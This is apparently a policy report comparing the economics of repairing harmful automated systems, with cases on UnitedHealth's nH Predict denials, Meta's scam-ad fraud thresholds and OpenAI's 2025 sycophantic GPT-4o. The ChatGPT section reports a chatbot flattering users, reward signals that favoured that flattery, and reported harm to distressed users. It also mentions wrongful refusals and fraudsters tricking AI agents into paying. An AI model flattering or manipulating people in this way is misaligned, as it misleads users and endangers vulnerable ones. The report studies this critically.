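An insurer gains more from a low claim rate than a car maker does. A car maker's repair can cost far less than compensating every victim, but when an insurer wrongly refuses care, the repair is to pay for that care. A patient who wins an appeal usually gets only the care that the insurer owed from the start.

Suppose that each refusal in the example saves the insurer $10,000, about what the plaintiff Glennette Kell says she paid for her nursing care. Approving all 10,000 patients would cost $100 million. Refusing them all and then paying the 928 who win at the 2024 rates would cost $9.3 million, plus the expense of handling appeals. The break-even claim rate is 100%, since the insurer comes out ahead as long as anyone gives up. To remove the gain under the multiplier rule, each successful appeal would have to cost the insurer about 11 times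 the price of the care, or about 556 times at the rates the plaintiffs allege. An ordinary Medicare appeal carries no multiplier, which leaves government fines, lawsuits and lost members to deter the insurer.

The answer under society's test is less certain, because some of the refused care may have been worth less than it cost. Dinerstein describes a peer-reviewed study in which nH Predict cut the use of post-hospital care by 13%, mostly by shortening long stays, without increasing deaths or readmissions. Stays at for-profit nursing homes fell most, which suggests that some of those homes had been keeping patients longer than necessary. But some patients could have been seriously harmed even if the averages did not change, and deaths and readmissions do not include a family's bills or a fall at home that doesn't require a hospital stay. If the tool does identify unnecessary stays, the insurer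 could keep using it and have a doctor with no targets to meet review each case. The repair cost would then be the extra reviewers and the longer stays they approved.

### The lawsuit so far

Patients ordinarily have to complete a four-level Medicare appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. They argued that UnitedHealth made this impossible by sending a new refusal after each successful appeal and conceding the few cases that came near the last level. Kell won an appeal on 27 September 2023, a day after UnitedHealth issued her next refusal.

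In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (February 2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted this account for the purposes of UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss and excused the plaintiffs from finishing their appeals. Otherwise, no patient in their position could have reached a court. He also held that the federal Medicare Act displaced five of their seven claims, including insurance bad faith and unfair competition. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth promises in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians will make the decisions. The central question is therefore who made the decisions, and the court could rule for either side without determining how accurate nH Predict is.

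The plaintiffs then asked for UnitedHealth's internal documents. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted much of the request in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026). She ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its policies on nursing-home claims since 2017, its analyses of nH Predict, its estimates of the savings from buying naviHealth, and records of how it assessed and paid the staff who recommended care. She cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the tool. That is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, though a change in policy or patient mix could also have raised the rate. She denied the plaintiffs the tool's source code and data, which she considered irrelevant to a contract claim.

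UnitedHealth's newest defence challenges how the plaintiffs measure their losses. Their main theory is that every member overpaid for a plan that promised decisions by doctors. Damages would then also go to people who never appealed or whom UnitedHealth never refused, so the company would no longer benefit from a low claim rate. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked in *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence based on the *filed-rate doctrine*, under which courts generally won't award damages that amount to revising a price filed with a regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit their prices to the federal government each year. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth had known about their theory for more than two years and that the late change would hurt their preparation.

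According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins allowed the amendment on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. She did not rule on whether the defence is sound. If it succeeds, the plaintiffs can still seek compensation for broken contracts, but UnitedHealth argues that such claims depend on each patient's circumstances and do not belong in a class action. The court had not certified a class by early September. If it never does, each patient would have to sue alone, and few would find that worthwhile for a loss of $10,000.

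### How often injured people claim

Insurance appeals are unusual because people denied coverage receive a letter explaining how to object. Studies of accidents, hospital errors and consumer settlements involve people who face different obstacles, and most of the claim rates in those studies are even lower.

The best-known American study of accident victims is *Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States* (1991), by Deborah Hensler and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They telephoned about 26,000 households to find people recently injured in accidents, and interviewed about 2,800 of them. This method also reached people who never claimed, who don't appear in court records or insurers' files. About one victim in ten tried to get money from whoever might be responsible, and about one in fifty sued. The share who tried to get money was 44% after road accidents, where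 the other driver is usually easy to identify and insured. It was 7% after accidents at work, where a separate compensation scheme usually replaces lawsuits, and 3% after all other accidents, which include many injuries from household products.

Many of these victims had nobody to blame, so the figures understate how often people with a good case claim. A study of New York hospitals published the same year avoided that problem. Russell Localio and colleagues had doctors review more than 30,000 patient records from 1984, and the doctors identified 280 patients injured by negligent treatment. Eight of the 280 had filed a malpractice claim. The share was under 2% after weighting to represent the whole state. A sick patient often can't tell the effects of a doctor's mistake from the course of the illness.

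The US Federal Trade Commission studied a much easier kind of claim in *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), using data it ordered from seven large settlement administrators on 149 consumer cases. The defendants had already agreed to pay, the administrators had notified customers directly, and in most cases a customer had only to return a form. In the median case that required a claim, 9% of the people notified sent one in. The average, weighted toward larger settlements, was 4%. A smaller share of people responded to notices sent by email than to those sent by post.

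| People who could claim | Share who did |
|---|---|
| Victims of road accidents (RAND) | 44% |
| Medicare Advantage patients refused prior authorization, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% |
| All accident victims (RAND) | 10% |
| Customers notified of a settlement (Federal Trade Commission) | 9% median, 4% weighted average |
| Victims of accidents away from roads and work (RAND) | 3% |
| Patients injured by hospital negligence (Localio and colleagues) | Under 2% |

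These rates include claimants who get nothing, so the claim rate in the developer's test is lower. The RAND and hospital studies are also more than 35 years old. The newer insurance data show that the rate can rise, from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. The 5% in the worked example at the start of this report is therefore a reasonable guess for an ordinary product, but too high for a fault that victims can't see.

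### Why people harmed by AI may claim less often

Road accident victims claim most often because they know that something went wrong, what caused it and whom to ask for money. People harmed by an AI system may know none of this. The Lokken plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth rarely showed patients the tool's predictions and refused requests for them, saying they were proprietary. A patient who receives a letter saying that more care is "not medically necessary" may reasonably assume that a doctor, not a model, made the judgement. The families of GM's victims were in a similar position before the recall.

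Harm is also harder to prove, because models of this kind often cause it by raising the risk of a bad outcome. A patient may go home a week sooner than a careful reviewer would have advised and then fall, but the patient might have fallen anyway. To show otherwise, the family would need to know what the model predicted, how much weight the reviewer gave it, and how similar patients fared with longer stays. The company holds all of those records, and even the Lokken plaintiffs, represented by several law firms, could not get the source code. A person wrongly turned down for a job or a loan has an even harder case, because the value of a lost opportunity is hard to measure.

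The people a system harms may also be the least able to complain. Lokken was 91, and Kell could not walk when her coverage ended. Patients can also die before their appeals are decided. The complaint quotes a hospital executive who said the full process takes up to two and a half years.

Some features of AI, however, make it easier for harmed patients to claim. A model applies the same method to everyone and can record each prediction, so one set of documents may prove the case for thousands of people. This is harder when thousands of employees make the decisions. Patients can also use a chatbot to draft an appeal in minutes. That removes some of the effort of claiming, but only for people who know there is something to appeal.

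## Meta's scam advertisements: fines set against revenue

People who lose money to a scam advertisement usually find out, but getting it back is harder because the fraudster has vanished and the platform that ran the ad has seldom had to repay anyone. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which staff at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, compared the company's income from such ads with the fines it expected to pay for running them. The documents are the closest modern counterpart to the Ford and GM memos of 1973, except that Meta's staff were forecasting payments to governments, not to victims. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints this story and several that followed it. Meta says the documents give a distorted picture.

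### How Meta's system treats a suspected fraud

Advertisers bid for space on Meta's platforms in automated auctions. Before the bidding, a model estimates the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if that estimate reaches 95%. Likely fraudsters with lower scores can keep advertising, but since 2024 they have had to pay more to win an auction, which Meta calls a "penalty bid". Meta also matches ads to each user's interests, so someone who clicks on one scam is likely to see more. Meta both develops and deploys this system, and the known defect is the fraud it lets through.

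A company that wanted to keep the cost of its mistakes as low as possible would ban an advertiser with fraud probability *p* when

*p* × cost of keeping a fraud > (1 − *p*) × cost of banning an honest advertiser.

A 95% threshold fits this rule only if banning one honest advertiser costs 19 times as much as keeping one fraud (0.95 ÷ 0.05). That may be true if Meta counts its lost ad sales but not users' lost savings. Meta keeps every advertiser the model scores at 90%, though nine in ten of them are frauds if the scores are accurate. In 2024 Meta blocked small advertisers only after flagging them for financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

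The penalty bid works like a tax on suspected fraud that Meta itself collects. If it raised the price by 20% and suspected scammers then bought 15% fewer ads, users would see fewer scams and Meta would earn 2% more from those advertisers (1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02). Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, argued that the policy is as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to deter scammers from placing them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, which would mean that the loss of sales outweighed the higher price.

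Meta's AI tools can also make a scam more persuasive. Horwitz, the lead reporter, bought test ads that offered a 10% weekly return, and more than 20,000 users saw them. Meta's software suggested ten new versions, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He declined them, but more than three dozen people replied to the original ads.

### What the internal figures cover

| Figure | What it covers |
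|---|---|
| About $16 billion, or 10.1% of 2024 revenue | Ads for scams, illegal gambling, banned goods and other prohibited content, as projected in late 2024 |
| About $7 billion a year | "Higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud; Meta showed users about 15 billion of them a day |
| $3.5 billion every six months | Scam ads of higher legal risk, such as those that impersonate a brand or a public figure |
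| Up to $1 billion | Penalties Meta expected from regulators over scam ads |
| 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million in the first half of 2025 | The most that the team vetting advertisers could cost the company |

The $7 billion and $3.5 billion figures come to the same amount over a year and probably cover much the same ads, so adding them would probably count much of the revenue twice.

The expected $1 billion in fines is 14% of a year's revenue from the riskiest ads and 6% of the $16 billion. Meta's staff wrote in a November 2024 document that six months of revenue from the legally risky ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

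Meta's profit from the ads is smaller than the revenue. A $1 billion fine would cancel the gain from one year's ads only if Meta kept less than 14 cents of each dollar. Its operating margin across the whole business was about 42% in 2024, and at that margin it would keep roughly $2.9 billion before the fine. Meta might lose less than that by removing the ads, because the next-highest bidder would take each vacant space, often at a slightly lower price. But a single fine may cover several years of ads, which would make it smaller relative to the revenue.

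Neither the fines nor the revenue includes the victims' losses. A fraudster who spends a dollar on ads expects to take more than a dollar from the people who see them, so $7 billion of such ads suggests losses of more than $7 billion a year, unless many of the ads were honest. Much of the revenue Meta would give up by repairing the system is therefore money that fraudsters took from users, and giving it up would be a cost to Meta but hardly a loss to society.

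Even if the vetting team made no mistakes, the $135 million limit on enforcement would let it remove only about 4% of the $3.5 billion in revenue that the legally risky ads earned in six months. The manager in charge noted that the limit also had to cover honest ads blocked in error. Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

### What happened when Meta cracked down on ads from China

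Meta earned more than $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, and its staff calculated that about 19% of this came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Staff then wrote that the company had asked the team to pause after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. At 2024 revenue from these advertisers, the difference between 9% and 16% is about $1.3 billion a year, more than the fine Meta expected.

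Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said, but the episode shows that Meta had a repair that worked. In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. Asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind the biggest spenders, one employee said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said those figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

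### Meta's reply

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said Meta had used the exercise to plan its spending against fraud. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta said the true share was below 10% but gave no other number. Meta had also set targets of 7.3% for the end of 2025 and 6% for the end of 2026, so it was planning at least some repair.

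A fall in user reports is weak evidence that there are fewer scams. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports users filed each week about fraudsters messaging them, and people who get no answer may stop reporting. Counts of removed ads don't show how many scams stayed up. Platformer notes that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, but Google is also the larger ad seller. An outside audit of a random sample of the ads users see would be much better evidence than user reports or removal counts.

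In 2022 Meta staff classed scam ads as "low severity" and a matter of bad "user experience", much as GM had classed its ignition switch defect as a customer convenience issue. By 2025 scams scored highest in Meta's internal ranking of regulatory, legal, financial and reputational risks.

### Why Meta verified advertisers in Taiwan

One repair is to check every advertiser's identity. Without these checks, a banned fraudster can open a new account under an invented name. Meta's staff thought the company could introduce checks in any country within six weeks. Universal checks would cost about $2 billion, and blocking unverified advertisers could lose Meta up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion on 2024 sales. Compared with $1 billion in fines, the repair is too expensive under the developer's test. Meta adopted what staff called a "reactive only" position, accepting universal checks only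 where the law required them. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and that other tools did more.

In 2024, Taiwan's regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. About $342 million of Meta's annual ad sales there came from ads that broke its rules, and fines for 1,900 unverified scam ads would equal that amount. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. In 2025, Taiwan fined it about $590,000 for four violations. The total penalty grew with each ad, whereas GM had reached the maximum American penalty after 5,000 cars.

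Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96%, although it had also built its own system to detect them. The immediate effect was smaller in Meta's tests, where checks in Taiwan and Singapore reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Meta's system also showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries. Staff recognized that this moved the harm as well as the revenue, so the penalty protected people in Taiwan partly by exposing people elsewhere to more scams.

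In Japan, Meta found a cheaper way to avoid such a rule. Japanese officials judged the problem by searching Meta's public ad library, so Meta staff ran the same searches, deleted the scams they found, and wrote of making them "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Japan did not require verification. Stone replied that the ads were also removed from Meta's platforms, which is true, but a regulator who checks only the searches Meta has already cleaned up will underestimate how many scams remain.

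### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

Defrauded users might receive none of the $1 billion Meta expected to pay in fines. To be compensated, each victim would have to bring a separate claim, or a court would have to order Meta to repay them.

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads in December 2025, and Santa Clara County, California, followed in May 2026. The county seeks penalties and repayment to victims, according to *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026) by BLB&G, a law firm working for the county. Rhode Island became the first state to sue, on 22 October. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* mentions penalties and an order to change Meta's conduct. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that the state also seeks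 repayment to consumers and *disgorgement*, the surrender of money earned unlawfully. Meta called Rhode Island's suit "unfounded".

Rob Leathern, a former Facebook product director, has proposed making platforms give up what they earn from scam ads, and Uren supports the idea. Such disgorgement would weaken the comparison that Meta's staff made, because a company has no reason to tolerate a fault for income it must hand over. It would be difficult to prove which ads were scams. Meta's own fraud scores could help, but a company that had to pay according to its scores would have a reason to build a model that gave lower ones.

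Users who sue for themselves must also contend with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects American platforms from liability for what other people post. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) covers a dispute over whether the law protects Meta in a suit by a consumer group. The defence is probably weaker where Meta's AI wrote part of the ad, and Rhode Island alleges that Meta helped create and refine the scams. *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) describes a proposed class action by people who lost money to cryptocurrency ads. In early October no court had certified the class, so victims had nothing to claim.

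Recent penalties suggest that the $1 billion forecast was too low. On 21 October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion in a case about privacy, not scams. Jurors had found 43.9 million violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000 (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The total came to $219 billion before the judge reduced it. Meta says it expects to win on appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

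On 3 December the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it criticizes Meta's failure to detect fake accounts and asks for measures such as advertiser verification. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue of nearly $201 billion. That is more than a year's income from the riskiest ads. Meta "firmly" rejects the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which cites the Associated Press.

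Stone said in October 2026 that Meta had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year, verified more advertisers and added warnings about suspicious contacts. He did not list a lower threshold for bans among these measures. By late 2025, advertisers that Meta considered verified already brought in 70% of its revenue, up from 55% in 2024.

### Duties to reimburse victims

Some countries require a third party, so far usually the bank, to repay fraud victims. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Meta pays nothing under this scheme, although a British regulator linked its products to 54% of payment scam losses in 2023.

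EU law has long treated a payment the customer never approved differently from one the customer made after being deceived. In *Payment services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a Polish woman who typed her login details into a fake bank website and lost about €700. Her bank refused a refund, blaming her carelessness. The court ruled in October that a bank must refund an unapproved payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can later try to recover the money from the customer, but must prove the negligence. It may refuse the immediate refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

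New EU payment rules, which negotiators agreed in November 2025, go further. Banks will have to repay customers in full when a fraudster posing as the bank tricks them into a payment, provided the customers report the fraud to the bank and the police. Platforms will also become liable for the first time. According to the Brussels Times' *EU reaches deal on greater protection from payment fraud, hidden fees*, a platform that leaves fraudulent content up after being notified must cover what banks have paid victims. The rules should apply about 21 months after official publication, so not before 2028, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026).

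This arrangement could solve much of the claim rate problem. Victims need only ask their bank, which may have repaid thousands of people over the same ad and so has the records and the motive to pursue Meta. But the platform owes nothing for a scam that nobody has reported, even if its own model rated the ad as likely fraud, and an ad can do most of its damage in the days before anyone reports it. Meta would therefore have a stronger reason to answer reports faster than to lower its 95% threshold.

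Meta's staff estimated that making the company liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is more than nine times the expected fines and close to the $9.9 billion total that verification might cost worldwide in its first year. The actual cost should be lower because the EU rule covers only content reported to the platform.

The payment rules also assume that the fraudster deceives a person. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, raises the case of a fraudster who tricks an AI agent into paying on its user's behalf. The user may have approved the agent without seeing the payment, and a bank could argue that this approval was enough.

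## ChatGPT's excessive agreement in 2025: what a repair costs in users and abilities

Meta's staff wrote down how much scam ads earned and what fines might cost. Nobody has published a comparable OpenAI document about the flattering ChatGPT of 2025, but the company's posts and interviews with its staff describe its repair decisions. Most of the drawbacks of those repairs were not engineering expenses. Twice that year, OpenAI returned users to a model that was still too eager to please, first to keep the model's abilities and then because paying customers demanded it.

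### How flattery won the tests

Researchers call a chatbot's habit of telling people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the default ChatGPT model for most users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had trained many candidate versions, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on small groups of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH praised people too much and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April.

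The user trial could hardly have caught the excessive agreement, because it counted return visits as a success. Usage data don't show whether a person returns every day because the chatbot agrees with everything or because it is useful.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the last stage of training. The model writes answers, and several *reward signals* score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

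Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings carry a fifth of the weight, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.72 to 0.66. If they carry two-fifths, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64.

OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that malicious users might do, and problems with the model's personality could not block one. GM had classified its ignition switch defect as a customer convenience issue, and Meta had classified scam ads as a user experience issue. These classifications had a similar effect at all three companies.

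Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned about sycophancy. OpenAI, which calls the launch "the wrong call", says they did not explicitly flag it, though some said the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This could matter in court, since a company that releases a product after its staff have identified the fault is in a worse position than one that overlooked it.

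### Going back only as far as March

Users noticed at once. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

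The earlier version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just complained that recent updates, which included GG, had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI went back no further than GG because an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one model, so a user gets the better coding and the flattery together. Separating them requires more training.

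OpenAI's accounts of the rollback don't give the size of those gains, and the company knew even less about the harm to users. In March, Altman and other leaders received a series of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Any comparison OpenAI made that April would have weighed a measurable gain in coding against a harm it had not measured, much as GM's engineers calculated the cost of a stronger switch with no figure for deaths.

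GPT-4o remained the default through the spring and early summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died.

### GPT-5 and the customers who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4o altogether, but paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

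GPT-5 still handled distress badly in difficult conversations. OpenAI released a further repair on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), and reported the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Kind of conversation | Drop in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated score of the August GPT-5 | Automated score of the October GPT-5 |
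|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI wrote the standard, chose hard examples on purpose, and ran the tests itself. The clinicians saw a real improvement, but a smaller one than the automated scores suggest, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. An outside comparison by Stanford psychiatrists and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, though GPT-5 could miss a harmful pattern that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

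Some users found the safer model cold. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on a performance ranking that autumn, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Low (2025).

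The memo's target for daily users is not evidence that OpenAI weakened a repair to reach it. The removal of the *router* comes closer to being such evidence. This part of ChatGPT sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before it answers, and it sent conversations showing signs of distress to models better suited to them. In December, OpenAI removed it for free users and those on the cheapest subscription, so both groups lost the distress safeguard too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which follows a report in WIRED, cites a source who said that the slow answers had reduced the number of daily users. OpenAI said that users preferred the ordinary chat and that its new fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety tests.

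### Why OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o

In a livestream in late October 2025, Altman said GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for the time being. By his account, OpenAI knew of the defect by then at the latest. The company had partly repaired it by sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, nine and a half months after Altman had called its recent versions too sycophantic. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision gave the Wall Street Journal another reason, which may also be true, in an article reprinted by To Vima: the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. The retirement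 was incomplete, because outside developers could keep building products with the model, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms.

By then, withdrawing GPT-4o cost OpenAI little. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the 0.1% of users still on the model at about 100,000 people, while the Journal says it could be hundreds of thousands. All of them paid at least $20 a month. If 100,000 people on the basic plan had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, and 500,000 cancellations would have cost it $120 million. Most of these users probably switched models instead of cancelling. OpenAI risked upsetting many more customers in August, when GPT-4o had only just stopped being the default.

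The last people to give up GPT-4o were also the most attached to it. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says it once talked him out of a suicide attempt, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions about its retirement. Such accounts cannot show what would have happened without the model, but the same is true of many accounts of harm. Society's test has to include the people who lost something they valued, and a warning and the choice to keep using the model would have suited some of them better than its withdrawal.

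### The parts of an AI repair cost

| Part of the cost | Figures from 2025 and 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and retraining | About 24 hours to roll back; more than 170 clinicians for the distress repair | Any sum in dollars |
| Lost abilities | Gains in maths, science and coding that OpenAI kept by going back only to March | The size of the gains |
| More refusals | None | A measured rate of wrongful refusals |
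| Extra computing | Up to 16% of all computing in some launches | The share due to distress alone |
| Lost use | 0.1% of users still on GPT-4o in January 2026; a goal of 5% more daily users | How many users each repair lost |

Engineering was probably a small part of the repair's cost. If each of the 170 clinicians worked 100 hours at $200 an hour, their work cost $3.4 million. Staff time and retraining would add to that.

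A repair need not permanently reduce a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a repair that keeps short notes of earlier warning signs so that the model can consider them in later conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe answers improved by 39% in tests involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in tests involving harm to others. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. User preference is the right measure of whether a repair will drive people away, although it misled OpenAI in April 2025 and does not measure safety here either.

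Refusals are harder to assess. In December 2025 Platformer observed that wrongful refusals seemed to have upset ChatGPT's users more than safety failures had. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 wrongly refused less often and also answered better on suicide and mental health, so reducing wrongful refusals may not conflict with improving safety for long. A month later, though, OpenAI was still promising fewer "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses".

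Computing is a running cost of repair that a car maker doesn't have. When OpenAI introduced gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that checks content against written rules, it said that this kind of safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. At that rate, safety reasoning increases the computing a service needs by 19%, from 84 units to 100. The 16% is a maximum, and the same checks also cover images, video and biology. The router also increased computing costs by raising the share of free users who reached a reasoning model from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

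Lost use is probably the largest part of the repair's cost, but OpenAI has published no figure for it. If, for illustration, a less flattering model lost 1% of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025, and each was worth $15 a year, the loss would be $120 million a year, about 35 times the estimate for the clinicians.

Society loses much less than that. A person who moves to Gemini still has a chatbot, and the hours people spend with a chatbot only because it flatters them may be worthless or harmful. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this finding does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes. A repair by one company can also send its most attached users to a more flattering rival, just as Meta's checks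 in Taiwan moved scam ads to other countries.

### Signs of illness are not harms

When OpenAI released its October 2025 repair, it estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 of 800 million weekly users. About two dozen lawsuits were pending in July 2026, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

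Fifty suits for 560,000 people is about one in 11,000, but that is not a claim rate, because signs of illness don't show that the product caused harm. Psychosis and mania occur in any large population, and someone who is already ill may tell ChatGPT about it and get sensible advice. OpenAI also warns that a test for something rare produces false alarms. If its method wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 healthy users, false alarms would make up 240,000 of the 560,000.

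OpenAI made the estimate after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, so it does not describe the months when the fault was worst. It also covers only one week and leaves out anyone ChatGPT harmed in other ways. The claim rate depends on how many of the 560,000 people became ill or got worse because of ChatGPT, which nobody has measured.

| Share of the 560,000 whom ChatGPT harmed (hypothetical) | People harmed | 50 suits as a share of them |
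|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 560 | 9% |
| 1% | 5,600 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 56,000 | 0.09% |

A better starting point is the number of people who report harm. By February 2026, the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. At that time, 13 lawsuits were before the California court that was combining them. That is about 4% of the number of cases, close to the share of victims who claimed after accidents away from roads and work. The figure is rough because the people who sued may not be among the 300. People who find a support group are probably also more likely to find a lawyer, while many others who were harmed may have found neither.

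OpenAI could estimate the harm much better. It already gives different versions of ChatGPT to different groups of users and compares how often they return, so it could also compare how often signs of psychosis appear in each group. Any increase among people with the more flattering version would be an estimate of the harm.

### What the families and the states allege

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make the chatbot more supportive in a crisis.

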